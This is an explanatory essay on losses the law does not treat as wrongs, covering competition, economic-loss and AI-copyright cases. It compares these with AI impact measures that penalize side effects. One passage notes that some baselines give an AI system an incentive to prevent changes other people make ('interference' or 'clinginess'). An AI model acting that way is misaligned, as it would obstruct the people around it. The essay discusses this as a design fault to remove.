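# Losses the law does not count as harm, and AI impact measures that penalize too much

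## What is a loss without a legal wrong, and what is an AI impact measure?

A man opens a burger stand beside a woman's burger stand and sells cheaper burgers. Her customers, who are free to eat where they like, switch to his. She loses sales and perhaps, in the end, her business. His choice caused her loss, but on those facts alone no English or American court will make him compensate her. Lawyers call this *damnum absque injuria* (also *damnum sine injuria*), Latin for a loss without a legal wrong. In plain English it is a lawful loss, meaning a loss that one person causes another and for which the law gives no remedy.

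Lawful losses are common. The first owner suffers a competition loss, as does anyone who wanted a customer, job or prize that somebody else won. Courts also reject most claims for pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury to the claimant's own person or property, as when a stranger carelessly causes a road to close and the shops along it lose business. Courts are also reluctant to compensate people for offence and disappointment. Some smaller cases fit none of these descriptions well. In American law, for example, a householder has traditionally had no claim for lost light when a neighbour builds high enough to shade her rooms.

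Some AI safety researchers want to prevent AI systems from causing damage that nobody thought to forbid. One proposal is the impact measure, a number for how much an AI system changes the world, which the designers subtract from the system's reward as a penalty. A measure that counts every change will also count the first owner's lost customers. Judges have spent centuries deciding which losses not to count, and the designers of an impact measure have to make the same decision.

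### Loss and legal wrong

A loss (*damnum*) is a setback to someone's interests, whether or not the law does anything about it. A legal wrong (*injuria*) is a breach of a legal duty owed to another person, even if that person loses nothing. Courts and legislatures sometimes use "damage" and "injury" interchangeably, but FindLaw's *Am Jur 2d*, an extract from a legal encyclopedia, gives a narrower usage in which "injury" is something done against a person's right and "damage" is the harm that results.

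The reverse of the burger stand's loss without a wrong is a wrong without a loss, and the standard American example involves a mobile home. Steenberg Homes, a Wisconsin company, had sold one to a neighbour of Harvey and Lois Jacque, and because of snow on the town road, the easiest way to deliver it was across the Jacques' land. Justice Bablitch's 1997 opinion for the Wisconsin Supreme Court recounts that the Jacques refused permission, but the company plowed a path through their snow-covered field and delivered the home anyway. The jury awarded the couple $1 in nominal damages, a token sum that recognizes a wrong when there is no loss to compensate, and $100,000 in punitive damages. Quimbee's case brief, *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes, Inc*, reports that the trial court set aside the punitive damages and the court of appeals agreed, but the Supreme Court reinstated them.

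Harvard Law School's *Google trespass on private road to photograph home garners $1 in damages* (2011) describes a couple who sued Google after one of its vehicles entered their private road to photograph their home for Street View. The courts dismissed their claims for invasion of privacy and mental distress but let the trespass claim stand, though nobody had harmed the road. The case settled for $1.

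English law has long recognized that a person can be legally wronged without suffering damage. In *Ashby v White* (1703), a constable had stopped a man from voting in a parliamentary election. Most of the court thought the man could not sue, and one judge reasoned that he had suffered no damage. Chief Justice Holt dissented, arguing that a person can sue over a cuff on the ear that costs him nothing, and a landowner can sue a stranger who rides over his ground without harming it. He argued that a man whom an official keeps from voting has likewise been deprived of something that was his. The House of Lords agreed with Holt.

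Negligence, the large branch of law that covers careless harm, works differently because it gives no claim until there is a loss. Johnson explains in *Existence of an Injury*, a chapter on American accident law, that even if a careless person breaches a duty, the other side has no case without some harm that money can compensate. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody owes no damages. The law requires a wrong before it will shift a loss to someone else, and for some wrongs, including negligence, it also requires a loss before anyone can sue.

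### Right, duty and liberty

Steenberg Homes wronged the Jacques, but the second burger stand does not wrong the first. The usual explanation is that the Jacques had a right over their field and the first owner had no right to her customers. That explanation depends on a strict use of the word "right" that comes mostly from Wesley Hohfeld, an American law professor. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), Hohfeld complained that lawyers used "right" for several different things and then drew false conclusions from the shared name.

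A right in his strict sense is a claim against another person, who owes the matching duty. If X has a right that Y stay off X's land, Y has a duty to X to stay off it, and both describe the same relation. A duty can also require someone to act. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights*, Y has contracted to paint X's house, so Y has a duty to X to paint it and X has a claim that Y do so.

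A liberty, which Hohfeld called a privilege, is the absence of a duty not to do something. X may walk onto X's own land because X owes nobody a duty to stay off. The liberty puts no duty on other people. It means only that they have no claim that X stay off.

Hohfeld illustrated the difference between a liberty and a right with a bowl of shrimp salad. Suppose its owners tell X that he may eat it if he can, but do not promise to let him. X now has a liberty to eat the salad, so he wrongs none of them if he manages it. If one owner holds the dish so tightly that X gets nothing, that owner has not wronged X either, because X had no right to have the owner let go. In Hohfeld's second version, X owns the salad and has contracted with Y, and only Y, never to eat it. X then has no liberty toward Y to eat it, but he still has that liberty toward everyone else. Rights and liberties in this sense always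 hold between particular people, so it makes little sense to ask whether an act is permitted without asking who could complain of it.

Like X with the first salad, each burger seller has a liberty to sell to anyone who wants to buy, but no right that customers come. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "protective perimeter" of other people's duties around most liberties. For example, people may have no specific right to walk down a public street, but laws against assault and false imprisonment still protect those who do. Similarly, the newcomer may take all of the first owner's customers, but he may not tip over her grill or threaten people in her queue.

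Hohfeld's scheme describes where the law has drawn its line, and he did not claim that it showed where the line ought to be. He criticized a judge, Lord Lindley, for inferring from a man's liberty to deal with willing customers that everyone else had a general duty not to interfere with those dealings. The liberty does not imply the duty, and Hohfeld thought that whether the law should add such a duty was "ultimately a question of justice and policy". Saying that the first owner has no claim because she has no right to her customers restates the outcome more exactly but does not justify it.

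Legal theorists long struggled to explain why the law allows some losses. Singer (1983), in *The Legal Rights Debate in Analytical Jurisprudence from Bentham to Hohfeld*, traces the difficulty to a conflict within liberal legal theory, which promises people both freedom to pursue their own interests and security from harm by others. More of either leaves less of the other. On Singer's reading, the classical English theorists, mainly Jeremy Bentham, John Austin and John Stuart Mill, eased the conflict by treating liberty as a sphere of acts that affect only the person who does them. The burger stand does not fit this account, because opening it is a clear exercise of liberty and may ruin the woman next door. Singer calls the failure to deal with lawful loss the greatest single fault of the classical theory and presents Hohfeld's article as the final break with it.

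### What an impact measure is for

The AI side of the subject begins with the problem of how to instruct a system. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, the system acts one step at a time. At each step it is in some state, which is a complete description of its surroundings at that moment, including, for example, where a robot stands and whether the vase in the hallway is whole. The system picks an action, which may be to do nothing, and receives a reward, a number the designer has assigned to that action in that state. Training pushes the system toward whatever earns the most reward over time.

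Anything an AI system's reward leaves out has no effect on its score. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a system whose task is to get from one point to another as quickly as possible. A vase stands on the shortest path and will break if the system walks into it. The reward covers only speed, so the system breaks the vase. Breaking it is a side effect, a change the task did not require, since the system could have walked around the vase and arrived slightly later.

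The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, then one for scratched floors and another for frightened cats. Krakovna and her colleagues, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, accept that this can be enough for a system with a narrow job, but they object that it takes a lot of human input and is unlikely to keep up as surroundings become more complex and varied. This is the reason for penalizing change in general. The system loses some reward for whatever it disturbs, so the designer no longer has to list what it must leave alone.

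A flat prohibition on lasting change would not work, as their other example shows. A system has to break eggs to make an omelette, and nobody can put an egg back together. A rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would therefore forbid the omelette, however much the system's owner wanted one. A penalty is more flexible because the system can weigh it against the reward for the task. The system goes around a vase because the penalty for breaking it is larger than the small gain from a shorter walk, but it still makes the omelette because the reward is larger than the penalty for breaking eggs. The designer sets a scaling factor that determines how heavily change weighs against the task.

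To compute the penalty, the designer has to choose a baseline and a deviation measure. The baseline is the state of the world to which the actual state is compared. It might be the starting state or the state that would have come about had the system done nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the second is the usual choice in this literature. The deviation measure is the rule that turns the difference between the two states into a number. Some rules look at which states the system could still reach. Others use auxiliary goals, which are unrelated to the task and serve only to test how far an action has changed what the system could still achieve. The rationale, according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), is that an action with large effects on many such goals probably has a large effect on the goal people had in mind. That paper builds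 on the method by adjusting the penalty's weight as the system runs, instead of using a fixed scaling factor, and gives formal guarantees on how often the system exceeds its limit.

Penalties of this kind are attractive largely because they can be value-agnostic, meaning they can work without information about what people value. Designers don't have to specify that vases are precious, for example. But a value-agnostic penalty also doesn't distinguish a precious vase from one its owner had meant to throw away. The system's only information about what people want comes from the reward for its task, which covers only that task.

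### Where the two subjects meet

Suppose an AI system runs the second burger stand. It earns reward for burgers sold, and its impact measure compares the actual world with a baseline in which the system did nothing. In that baseline, the first stand keeps its customers. A measure that counts all change therefore penalizes the system for the first stand's lost customers as well as for anything the system broke while setting up.

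Whether a task requires a change is a separate question from whether the change wrongs anyone. An omelette made with eggs taken without permission from a neighbour's kitchen still requires broken eggs, but it wrongs the neighbour. Every competitor has to take some custom from its rivals, and a large enough reward will outweigh an impact measure's penalty for that loss. But the same reward would also outweigh the penalty for other changes of the same measured size, such as flattening someone's flower bed, for which the law would hold the system's owner responsible.

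An impact measure can also penalize a wrong too little. The mobile home's path through the snow on the Jacques' field would last only until the thaw, so a rule that penalizes lasting differences in what remains possible would penalize it very little.

Lawful losses show at least that a measure penalizing a system for every customer it wins will over-penalize, meaning that it will penalize changes nobody has good reason to forbid. Whether careful tuning can fix this, or whether any measure that ignores what people are entitled to will have the problem, depends on how the baseline and the deviation measure work in detail. Some baselines do something worse than make the system too timid. They penalize it for changes that other people make, which gives it an incentive to prevent those changes. This fault is called interference or clinginess, and Krakovna and colleagues designed their own measure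 partly to get rid of it.

Many philosophers think no one can draw the line between losses that are legal wrongs and losses that are not without first saying who has which rights. *Competition Wrongs* (Cornell, 2020) quotes two of them. Arthur Ripstein lists harms that wrong nobody, such as when a better mousetrap takes a rival's customers or an earlier passenger takes the last seat on the bus. Ronald Dworkin compares people to swimmers in separate lanes, each of whom may win even though another must then lose, and holds that no one could lead a life at all if the law forbade "bare competition harm". Both think these cases involve no violation of a right. If they are right, a designer who wants an AI system to disregard the first owner's lost customers must give it an account of everyone's rights, which would be longer than the list that includes vases and cats.

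Cornell agrees that a competitor who wins customers by selling a better burger wrongs nobody, but he denies that this is because the first owner has no right to those customers. On his account, a competitor who wins the same customers by false advertising does wrong her, and she may resent it as a grievance of her own, although she has no more right to the customers in this case than in the first.

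## Why may a business lawfully take its rival's customers?

In 1410, English judges decided a case much like that of the burger stands. John Hamlyn and Richard Darcy taught at the grammar school in Gloucester, where the Prior of Llanthony claimed an ancient right to appoint the schoolmasters. Thomas More then opened another school in the town. Boston University School of Law's *Legal History*, a database of medieval law reports, records that the two masters had charged 40 or 24 pence per child each quarter but could get only 12 pence after More arrived. They sued him for the damage.

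Their lawyer, William Skrene, compared the school to a market. The holder of a medieval market had a privilege, usually from the Crown, and could sue anyone who harmed his market by setting up a rival one. Justice Hankford replied that a mill owner has no claim against a neighbour who reduces his profits by building another mill, but does have one if the neighbour stops the water from reaching his mill. He said there can be damage *absque injuria*, without a legal wrong.

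Justice Hill thought that the masters held their posts only for a time and owned nothing that More could have invaded, and that having a second qualified teacher was charitable and convenient for the people. Chief Justice Thirning observed that a man who hires a private tutor also costs the town's schoolmaster some fees. He also said that teaching children was a spiritual matter, and that the claim depended on the Prior's title, which a royal court could not try. The masters lost and had to pay a penalty for suing. Thirning's point about jurisdiction alone would have defeated them, so the case is weaker authority for a freedom to compete than its fame suggests.

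### Ducks, tea ships and electricity

*Keeble v Hickeringill* (1707) depended on the difference between Hankford's two millers. Samuel Keeble made good money from a decoy pond, equipped for catching wild ducks. Edmund Hickeringill stood on his own land and fired guns to frighten the ducks away. *Keeble v Hickeringhall*, one of several reports of the case, whose spellings vary, records his defence that he had never set foot on Keeble's land and that the ducks, being wild, did not belong to Keeble.

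Chief Justice Holt, who had dissented in *Ashby v White* four years earlier, ruled for Keeble. Holt said that a man may open a school next to another and draw away its scholars, and the loss is *damnum absque injuria*, a loss without legal injury. But he may not shoot at the scholars to frighten them away. Keeble would also have had no claim if Hickeringill had built his own decoy and lured the ducks to it. In a shorter report of the case, *Keeble v Hickeringall*, Holt treats catching wildfowl as a trade and gives Keeble the same protection as any tradesman whose business someone damages. Keeble therefore won without any right to the ducks themselves, because he had a right that other people not use guns to keep them off his pond.

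*Mogul Steamship v McGregor* (1892) tested how far a business may go when it uses only prices and bargains. Shipowners in the China tea trade formed an association that offered a 5% rebate to merchants who shipped only with members and forbade its agents to deal with outsiders. When the Mogul company, which had been shut out, sent ships to collect tea, the association sent more ships and undercut it. Mogul claimed that this was a conspiracy to injure its trade.

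Mogul lost in the Court of Appeal and again in the House of Lords. Lord Justice Bowen accepted that Mogul had a right to trade, but said its rivals had the same right. He listed what a trader may not do, including fraud, intimidation, obstruction and procuring the violation of someone's contractual rights, and found that the association had done none of these things. Lord Justice Fry thought judges could not separate fair from unfair competition. In the House of Lords, Lord Bramwell asked what could be unfair "that is neither forcible nor fraudulent". He also noted that Mogul had once taken part in the practices it was complaining about.

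Britain's Competition Act 1998 now prohibits cartels like the one in *Mogul*. Mogul would lose just as much today, but Parliament has since imposed a duty that the shipowners did not owe in the 1880s.

American courts reached the same rule, and in 1939 they applied it to competition from the government. Congress had created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that built dams and sold their electricity. Nineteen private power companies sued to stop it, arguing that the statute behind it was unconstitutional. The TVA admitted that it would cause them substantial damage but replied that the damage was *damnum absque injuria*.

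In *Tennessee Electric Power Co. v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1939), Justice Roberts wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the power companies could challenge the statute only if the TVA was invading one of their legal rights. Such a right could come from property, contract, protection against a tort (a civil wrong such as trespass or fraud), or a statute that confers a privilege. The companies pointed to their charters and local franchises, but they conceded that none of the franchises was exclusive, and the Court held that nothing in the charters or franchises gave them a right to be free from competition. The suit therefore failed, and the Court did not decide whether the statute was constitutional.

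American courts no longer accept that last step. In *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations v. Camp* (1970), firms that sold data processing challenged a federal ruling that let banks sell it too, and the Supreme Court allowed them to sue because the new competition would cost them money. A business can now rely on a loss from competition to sue on the ground that an official broke the law, but it still cannot recover the loss merely because a competitor caused it.

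### The case for letting the loss lie

Hohfeld's analysis does not explain why the liberty to compete should exist, and judges have often not explained it either. Hill's remark about convenience to the people contains the beginnings of the usual answer, which Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) sets out in full.

Mill holds that society may restrain a person only to prevent harm to others, but he warns that such harm does not always justify restraint. Whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's loss, "from their wasted exertion and their disappointment". Mill thinks mankind does better on the whole if people pursue their aims undeterred by this. Society therefore recognizes no legal or moral right of disappointed competitors to be spared such suffering, and interferes only against fraud, treachery and force.

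Singer's complaint that the classical theorists treated liberty as a sphere of acts affecting only the actor does not fit this passage well. Mill calls trade "a social act" and says that it falls in principle within society's jurisdiction. He defends free trade because it gives buyers cheap and good products, and he says this ground is different from the principle of individual liberty. Applied to the second burger stand, his defence is thus a prediction about what happens when people are allowed to compete. He concedes that bad institutions cause some of the conflicts in which one person's gain is another's loss.

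Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, made a similar argument in *Vegelahn v. Guntner* (1896). A furniture maker had obtained an order against striking workers picketing his building. Holmes, dissenting, wrote that a man may open a shop in a town too small for two, expecting and intending to ruin the shopkeeper already there. The law allows this, he said, because people generally accept that "free competition is worth more to society than it costs". He thought the same reasoning covered workers who combine to get higher wages. A year later, in *The Path of the Law*, he added that such judgments may vary with time and place.

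Mill and Holmes justify competition as a general practice, but in some cases it will do more harm than good. Lord Bramwell gave an example in *Mogul*. Some people, he said, would happily see a second railway built beside an existing one because only the two companies would suffer, as though their owners' wealth were not part of the community's.

The argument also does not show that the woman next door should bear the cost. If everyone gains from competition, that is a reason to allow the second stand to open, but the newcomer could still be required to pay her, just as governments usually pay the owner when they take land for a road.

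Suppose a burger costs $6 to make and the older stand sells it for $10, a profit of $4. The newcomer has the same costs but charges $8, a profit of $2. If he had to compensate the older stand's owner for each customer he won, he would owe $4 for every $2 he earned, so he would never open. He could afford to pay only if his costs were lower than hers by at least as much as he had cut the price. A duty to compensate would therefore protect her margin and deprive customers of most price cuts. In this example, the customer and the newcomer each gain $2, which together equal her $4 loss. This is roughly why the economist and judge Richard Posner regards such losses as transfers.

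This is a better answer to the practical question than to the moral one. It rules out a private claim against the competitor, but her loss may still be unfair to her, and a state could respond with unemployment benefits or retraining, paid for by everyone who gains from cheaper burgers.

### Fraud, force and other people's contracts

Mill's exceptions for fraud and force closely match the law. The newcomer may not tell people that the older stand's meat is rotten when he knows it isn't, pass his burgers off as those of the older stand's owner, or threaten her customers. If he does, she may recover the profits she lost as a result, but she could not recover the same profits if she had lost them because he charged less.

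Inducing a breach of contract is a less obvious exception, because it need not involve lies or threats. The standard American case is *Imperial Ice Co. v. Rossier*, decided by the California Supreme Court in 1941. Coker had sold his ice business and promised not to sell ice in the same territory, and Imperial Ice later acquired the right to enforce that promise. When Coker began selling ice there again, Imperial Ice alleged that his suppliers had persuaded him to break his promise so that they could sell him ice.

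The suppliers argued that they were only competing. Justice Traynor answered that a competitor's wish to make money does not justify inducing someone to break a contract, since society generally values the stability of contracts above the freedom to compete. He added that the suppliers would not have been liable if they had merely sold ice to Coker without actively inducing the breach, even though Coker used the ice to break his promise.

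The new burger stand therefore may not persuade the older stand's baker to break a contract to supply buns, even by offering him a better price. The older stand has a right to the buns because the baker promised them, but it has no such right to the business of customers who eat there out of habit. Once the contract expires, the newcomer may bid for the buns like anyone else.

### Competing out of spite

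The rule so far concerns how a competitor wins. Suppose that he uses only lawful means, but his motive is to ruin his rival.

In *Tuttle v. Buck* (1909), Tuttle, a barber in the village of Howard Lake, Minnesota, alleged that Buck, a wealthy local banker, had set out to destroy his business. According to the complaint, Buck urged people to stay away, and when that was not enough he opened and staffed a rival barber shop with no interest in making money from it. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that taking a rival's customers by charging less is generally legitimate. But it held that a man does wrong if he opens a competing business regardless of his own loss, solely to drive a competitor out, intending to withdraw once he has succeeded. The court was ruling on whether Tuttle's allegations, if true, would support a claim, so its decision doesn't establish that Buck did any of this.

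The House of Lords had already taken the opposite view of motive. In *Bradford v Pickles* (1895), a landowner's digging on his own land interfered with underground water flowing to the city of Bradford's supply. The city said he was trying to force it to buy him out. The Lords held that he was entitled to take the water and that his motive, however bad, did not matter.

*Allen v Flood* (1898) extended the point to people's livelihoods. Ironworkers repairing a ship objected to two shipwrights on the same job who had previously done ironwork, which the ironworkers' union regarded as its members' trade. Allen, a union official, told the employer that the ironworkers would walk out unless the shipwrights went. The employer had hired the shipwrights by the day and let them go without breaking any contract. A jury found that Allen had acted maliciously, but the Lords ruled for him by six to three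 because he had threatened nothing unlawful. Several of them had to explain away *Keeble*, where the complaint had alleged malice, and the usual reading since has been that Hickeringill was liable for the nuisance of his guns.

English law makes an exception for people who combine mainly to injure someone. One reason for treating a group differently, which Lord Bramwell gave in *Mogul*, is that a person may be able to withstand one opponent but not several.

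On the facts alleged in *Tuttle*, the Minnesota rule seems to follow better from the argument for competition. Holmes defended damage done as a means to victory in trade but expressly excluded damage done "for its own sake". A banker who plans to close his barber shop as soon as the barber has left town gives the village cheap haircuts for a few months and then leaves it without a barber. The English rule is easier to apply. Anyone who loses customers can claim that the winner is malicious, and it would be expensive for every newcomer to prove otherwise. Lord Bramwell considered a village shopkeeper who sells an article at cost so that his rival will stop selling it, and thought him plainly not liable. The shopkeeper would probably escape liability under *Tuttle* too, as long as he meant to stay in business and profit later. The two rules differ mainly in how they treat people like Buck,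 who must be rare.

### Profits from a rival's failure

The cases so far depended on whether the defendant did anything wrong. In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed the defendant had acted unlawfully and still refused to compensate the loss.

Brunswick made bowling equipment and sold much of it on credit. When the bowling boom ended in the 1960s, many bowling centres could not pay, and Brunswick took over more than 200 of them and kept them running. Three competing centres sued. They argued that Brunswick was so much larger than other operators that its takeovers broke the Clayton Act, an antitrust law that forbids acquisitions likely to lessen competition substantially. They sought damages for the customers they would have gained if Brunswick had let the centres near them close. A jury awarded them about $2.4 million, which the statute required the court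 to triple.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the award. Justice Marshall wrote that a plaintiff must prove "antitrust injury", meaning a loss of the kind the antitrust laws aim to prevent, caused by whatever makes the defendant's conduct unlawful. Brunswick's purchases might have been unlawful because its size could eventually let it crush smaller rivals. But the plaintiffs' loss had nothing to do with Brunswick's size, since they would have lost the same profits if a small local buyer had rescued the centres or if the centres had found the money to pay their debts. Their loss came from continued competition, and Marshall thought it perverse to award damages for that under laws meant to protect competition.

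The jury's figure was accurate in one sense, because the plaintiffs were poorer than they would have been if Brunswick had bought nothing. An impact measure with a do-nothing baseline makes the same comparison, so it would also count their lost profits as an effect of the purchase.

### AI-generated works and human authors

American courts now disagree about whether copyright law should count a much larger loss from competition as harm. Companies train AI models on books and articles, and the models can then produce text that competes with those works. If readers buy the new text instead, human authors lose sales even when it copies none of their sentences.

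Copying a whole book without permission ordinarily infringes copyright unless the copying is "fair use", which judges decide by weighing four factors. The first covers the purpose of the use, including whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose or adds something new. The fourth is the effect of the use on the original's market or value.

The Supreme Court had already excluded one kind of market loss from the fourth factor in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about the rap group 2 Live Crew's parody of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman". Justice Souter wrote that when a "lethal parody", like a scathing theatre review, kills demand for the original, the Copyright Act does not treat the loss as harm. The Act does count the demand that an infringing copy takes for itself, which differs from demand lost because a parody made the original look ridiculous.

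AI-generated books fall awkwardly between parodies and pirated copies. They take readers who might have bought a human author's book, but so does every new novel. In June 2025, two federal judges in the same California district ruled two days apart and disagreed about whether such losses count as harm.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the company that makes the AI model Claude. *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Sher Tremonte, reports that Judge Alsup found the training "exceedingly transformative" and compared it to a person reading books, remembering their themes and style, and writing something new. When the authors argued that the model would produce a flood of competing works, he answered that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well. He said copyright exists to encourage original works, not to protect authors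 against competition. His reasoning is close to Hill's about the second schoolmaster in Gloucester.

Alsup did not excuse Anthropic for keeping pirated books in a central library. Anthropic settled the claims over those books for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. The money pays for unlawful copying, not for competition from Claude's output.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over Meta's Llama models. Judge Chhabria thought the comparison with schoolchildren failed, because one person using an AI model can produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the time that writing normally takes. He called the resulting harm "market dilution" and regarded it as a form of substitution, unlike the harm from a parody. A reader who buys an AI-generated romance instead of a human author's has replaced one with the other, even if neither book copies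 the other. He still ruled for Meta because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence that the market for their books was being diluted, so his remarks on dilution did not decide the case. A month earlier, the U.S. Copyright Office had endorsed the theory in a report on AI training, while admitting that it was in uncharted territory.

The dispute resembles *Brunswick*, where the defendant's conduct was also arguably unlawful and the loss came from competition that the conduct had made possible. On that analogy, copyright law should not count dilution as harm, because copying is wrong for taking an author's expression, and a rival novel that takes none of it causes only a competition loss. Chhabria's side can reply that the fourth factor concerns the effect of the use, and that copying the books produced the competitor. Nobody disputes that the same flood of novels would be lawful if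 it came from a model trained only on books whose authors had agreed, so the question is whether the model was built from books used without permission.

Scale is a weaker reason for treating the loss as harm. Hamlyn and Darcy lost at least half of their fee and had no claim, and nothing in the competition cases limits how many customers a rival may take. A better argument from scale starts with Mill's and Holmes's reason for allowing competition, which is that society gains more from it than it loses. If large amounts of cheap text left too few people able to earn a living by writing, readers might eventually lose as well. That would be evidence against allowing the competition in this market, but courts have so far seen little such evidence.

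The Third Circuit became the first appeal court to rule on fair use in AI training when it decided *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* on 29 September 2026. ROSS had built an AI search tool for lawyers, trained on material that drew on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' research service Westlaw. The court held that this was not fair use. The National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* reports that the court found ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best", because the tool did what Westlaw already did and ROSS hoped to replace Westlaw.

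The court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI because the tool returned passages from existing judicial opinions and could not write anything new. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* therefore lists as an open question whether a model's ability to produce vast quantities of competing works counts as market harm.

The Third Circuit also counted damage to a developing market for licensing headnotes as training data. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), another law firm's analysis, points out that this is hard to reconcile with the California rulings. Alsup and Chhabria had both refused to count lost licence fees for training. Chhabria's reason was that counting them is circular, because authors lose a fee only if they were entitled to charge one, and that is what the fair use analysis is supposed to decide. Dilution avoids this circularity, because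 a lost sale is a real loss whether or not the author had any right to prevent it.

Jing argues in *AI Exposes Flaws in Copyright's Focus on Transformativeness in Fair Use* that courts came to rely on transformativeness partly because earlier transformative uses seldom replaced the original in the market. AI models can be transformative and still replace the original, so Jing would give more weight to the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the original's market.

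The next ruling may come from New York, where news publishers and others are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), a summary by the newspaper's automated newsroom, reports that the Justice Department filed a statement in that case on 1 September 2026, relying on *Bartz* to argue that training is transformative. Three days later, OpenAI asked the court to rule that training on news articles is fair use. The newspaper had found no decision by 5 November.

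## Why can most people not recover money lost through someone else's carelessness?

People who lose money because a contractor carelessly digs through a power cable usually have no claim, unless the carelessness also injured them or damaged something they own. A business that loses customers to a rival has no claim either, but society wants businesses to compete, and nobody wants contractors to cut power cables.

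The standard English case is *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973). Spartan Steel's factory in Birmingham melted alloys in an electric furnace around the clock. Contractors digging up a nearby road cut the electricity board's cable to the factory, and the power stayed off for more than 14 hours. The judgment on judy.legal lists three sums that Spartan claimed. To stop the metal in the furnace from solidifying, the company had to melt it with oxygen and pour it out, which cut its value by £368. Spartan also lost the £400 profit it would have made on that melt, and £1,767 profit on four more melts it could have put through the furnace during the power cut.

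The contractors admitted they had been careless, so the only dispute was about the amount. The trial judge awarded all £2,535, but the Court of Appeal reduced the award to £768, the sum of the first two items.

Lord Denning said the question was one of policy. Power cuts are a common hazard, he said, and most people put up with them. They can install a generator, insure themselves or make up the work the next day. If everyone could sue, some of the claims would be inflated or false. He also thought it better for many people to bear small losses than for one contractor to bear the total. He had taken the same view in an earlier cable case, *SCM (United Kingdom) Ltd v W J Whittall and Son Ltd* (1970). Lord Justice Edmund Davies dissented in *Spartan Steel* because the £1,767 was as foreseeable and as direct a result of the carelessness as the £400.

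Spartan recovered the £400, though it was only lost profit, because it resulted from damage to Spartan's own metal. If the furnace had been empty when the power failed, Spartan would have lost the profit on five melts and recovered nothing.

### Three American refusals

Holmes, by then on the U.S. Supreme Court, wrote the opinion in *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927). A dry dock had carelessly damaged the propeller of the steamship *Bjornefjord*. The claimants were time charterers, who had hired the ship for a period but did not own it. The damage left them unable to use it for two weeks in August 1917. They won in both lower courts.

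Holmes ruled against the charterers. He reasoned that damaging the propeller wronged only its owners. The dock did not know about the charter, and someone who damages another person's property does not become liable to a third person merely because the owner had a contract with them. "The law does not spread its protection so far," he wrote. He based the decision on whose right the dock had violated, and the legal theorists Peter Benson and Robert Stevens have since explained the whole exclusion in terms of rights.

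New York's highest court gave a different reason in *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods v. Finlandia Center* (2001). In December 1997 part of an office tower's wall fell onto Madison Avenue, and the city closed 15 busy blocks for two weeks. A 24-hour delicatessen half a block away stayed shut for five weeks. The court heard the delicatessen's claim together with those of a nearby shop and of a law firm that had lost access to its offices when a construction hoist collapsed near Times Square.

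Chief Judge Kaye held that a landowner's duty to take care does not cover neighbours who lose only money. She found no principled way to compensate the delicatessen and the law firm while refusing everyone else who had lost income in the closed streets, such as taxi drivers and hot dog vendors. She conceded that any limit would be partly arbitrary and would shut out some people whose losses were foreseeable.

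California's Supreme Court had been more generous in *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), when it let an airport restaurant sue a contractor who was late in renovating its premises, although the contractor's agreement was with the county that owned the airport. But in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the same court rejected claims for lost trade that businesses had brought against a gas company. The company's storage well near the Los Angeles suburb of Porter Ranch had leaked for almost four months, and thousands of households had moved out. The businesses were all within five miles of the leak.

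Justice Cuéllar wrote for a unanimous court that the contractor's work in *J'Aire* was meant to affect one particular restaurant, while the gas company had no such connection with the shops of Porter Ranch. He also found the five-mile limit unworkable. A shop just beyond it might have lost as much as one just inside, and each business that lost customers would have bought less from its own suppliers.

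### The fear of endless claims

Both Kaye and Cuéllar relied on a worry that Benjamin Cardozo, then New York's chief judge, had expressed in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). An accounting firm had certified the books of an insolvent rubber importer and given it 32 signed copies, knowing that lenders would see them. Ultramares relied on one when it lent the importer money. Cardozo let Ultramares pursue a claim against the accountants for fraud but not for carelessness. He wrote that if accountants were liable for carelessness, a thoughtless slip might expose them to claims of unpredictable size, over an unpredictable period, from an "indeterminate class" of people.

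The argument depends on the fact that financial damage spreads further than physical damage. A fire burns only what it reaches, but when a street closes, a delicatessen loses sales, its staff lose shifts, its baker loses orders and its landlord may lose rent, and each of them then spends less elsewhere. If everyone could recover such losses, a driver who caused a collision on a busy bridge could owe money to people across the city.

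The concern about indeterminate liability explains *Ultramares* and *532 Madison* fairly well, but it does not fit *Robins*. The dock faced one claim, by a known group of charterers, for two weeks' use of one ship. If the owners had been running the ship themselves, they could have recovered for those two weeks, and the dock would have paid about as much. Spartan's loss was no more indeterminate, since Spartan had calculated it at £1,767 and the contractors knew that the cable ran straight to its factory. A large number of claimants is not enough to bar recovery either, since everyone injured by a careless explosion may sue, even if there are thousands.

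Defenders of the exclusion reply that people should judge it as a general rule, not by its results in the easiest cases. The federal appeals court in New Orleans took this position in *Louisiana v. M/V Testbank* (1985), after two ships collided, spilled a toxic chemical and closed a waterway used by much of the region. The majority thought that if judges asked in each case whether a loss was foreseeable enough, nobody could predict the answer before a trial. Businesses and their insurers can plan around a simple rule, even if it is sometimes harsh. Denning's point about insurance also supports the rule, since a factory knows far better than a road contractor what a day without power would cost it.

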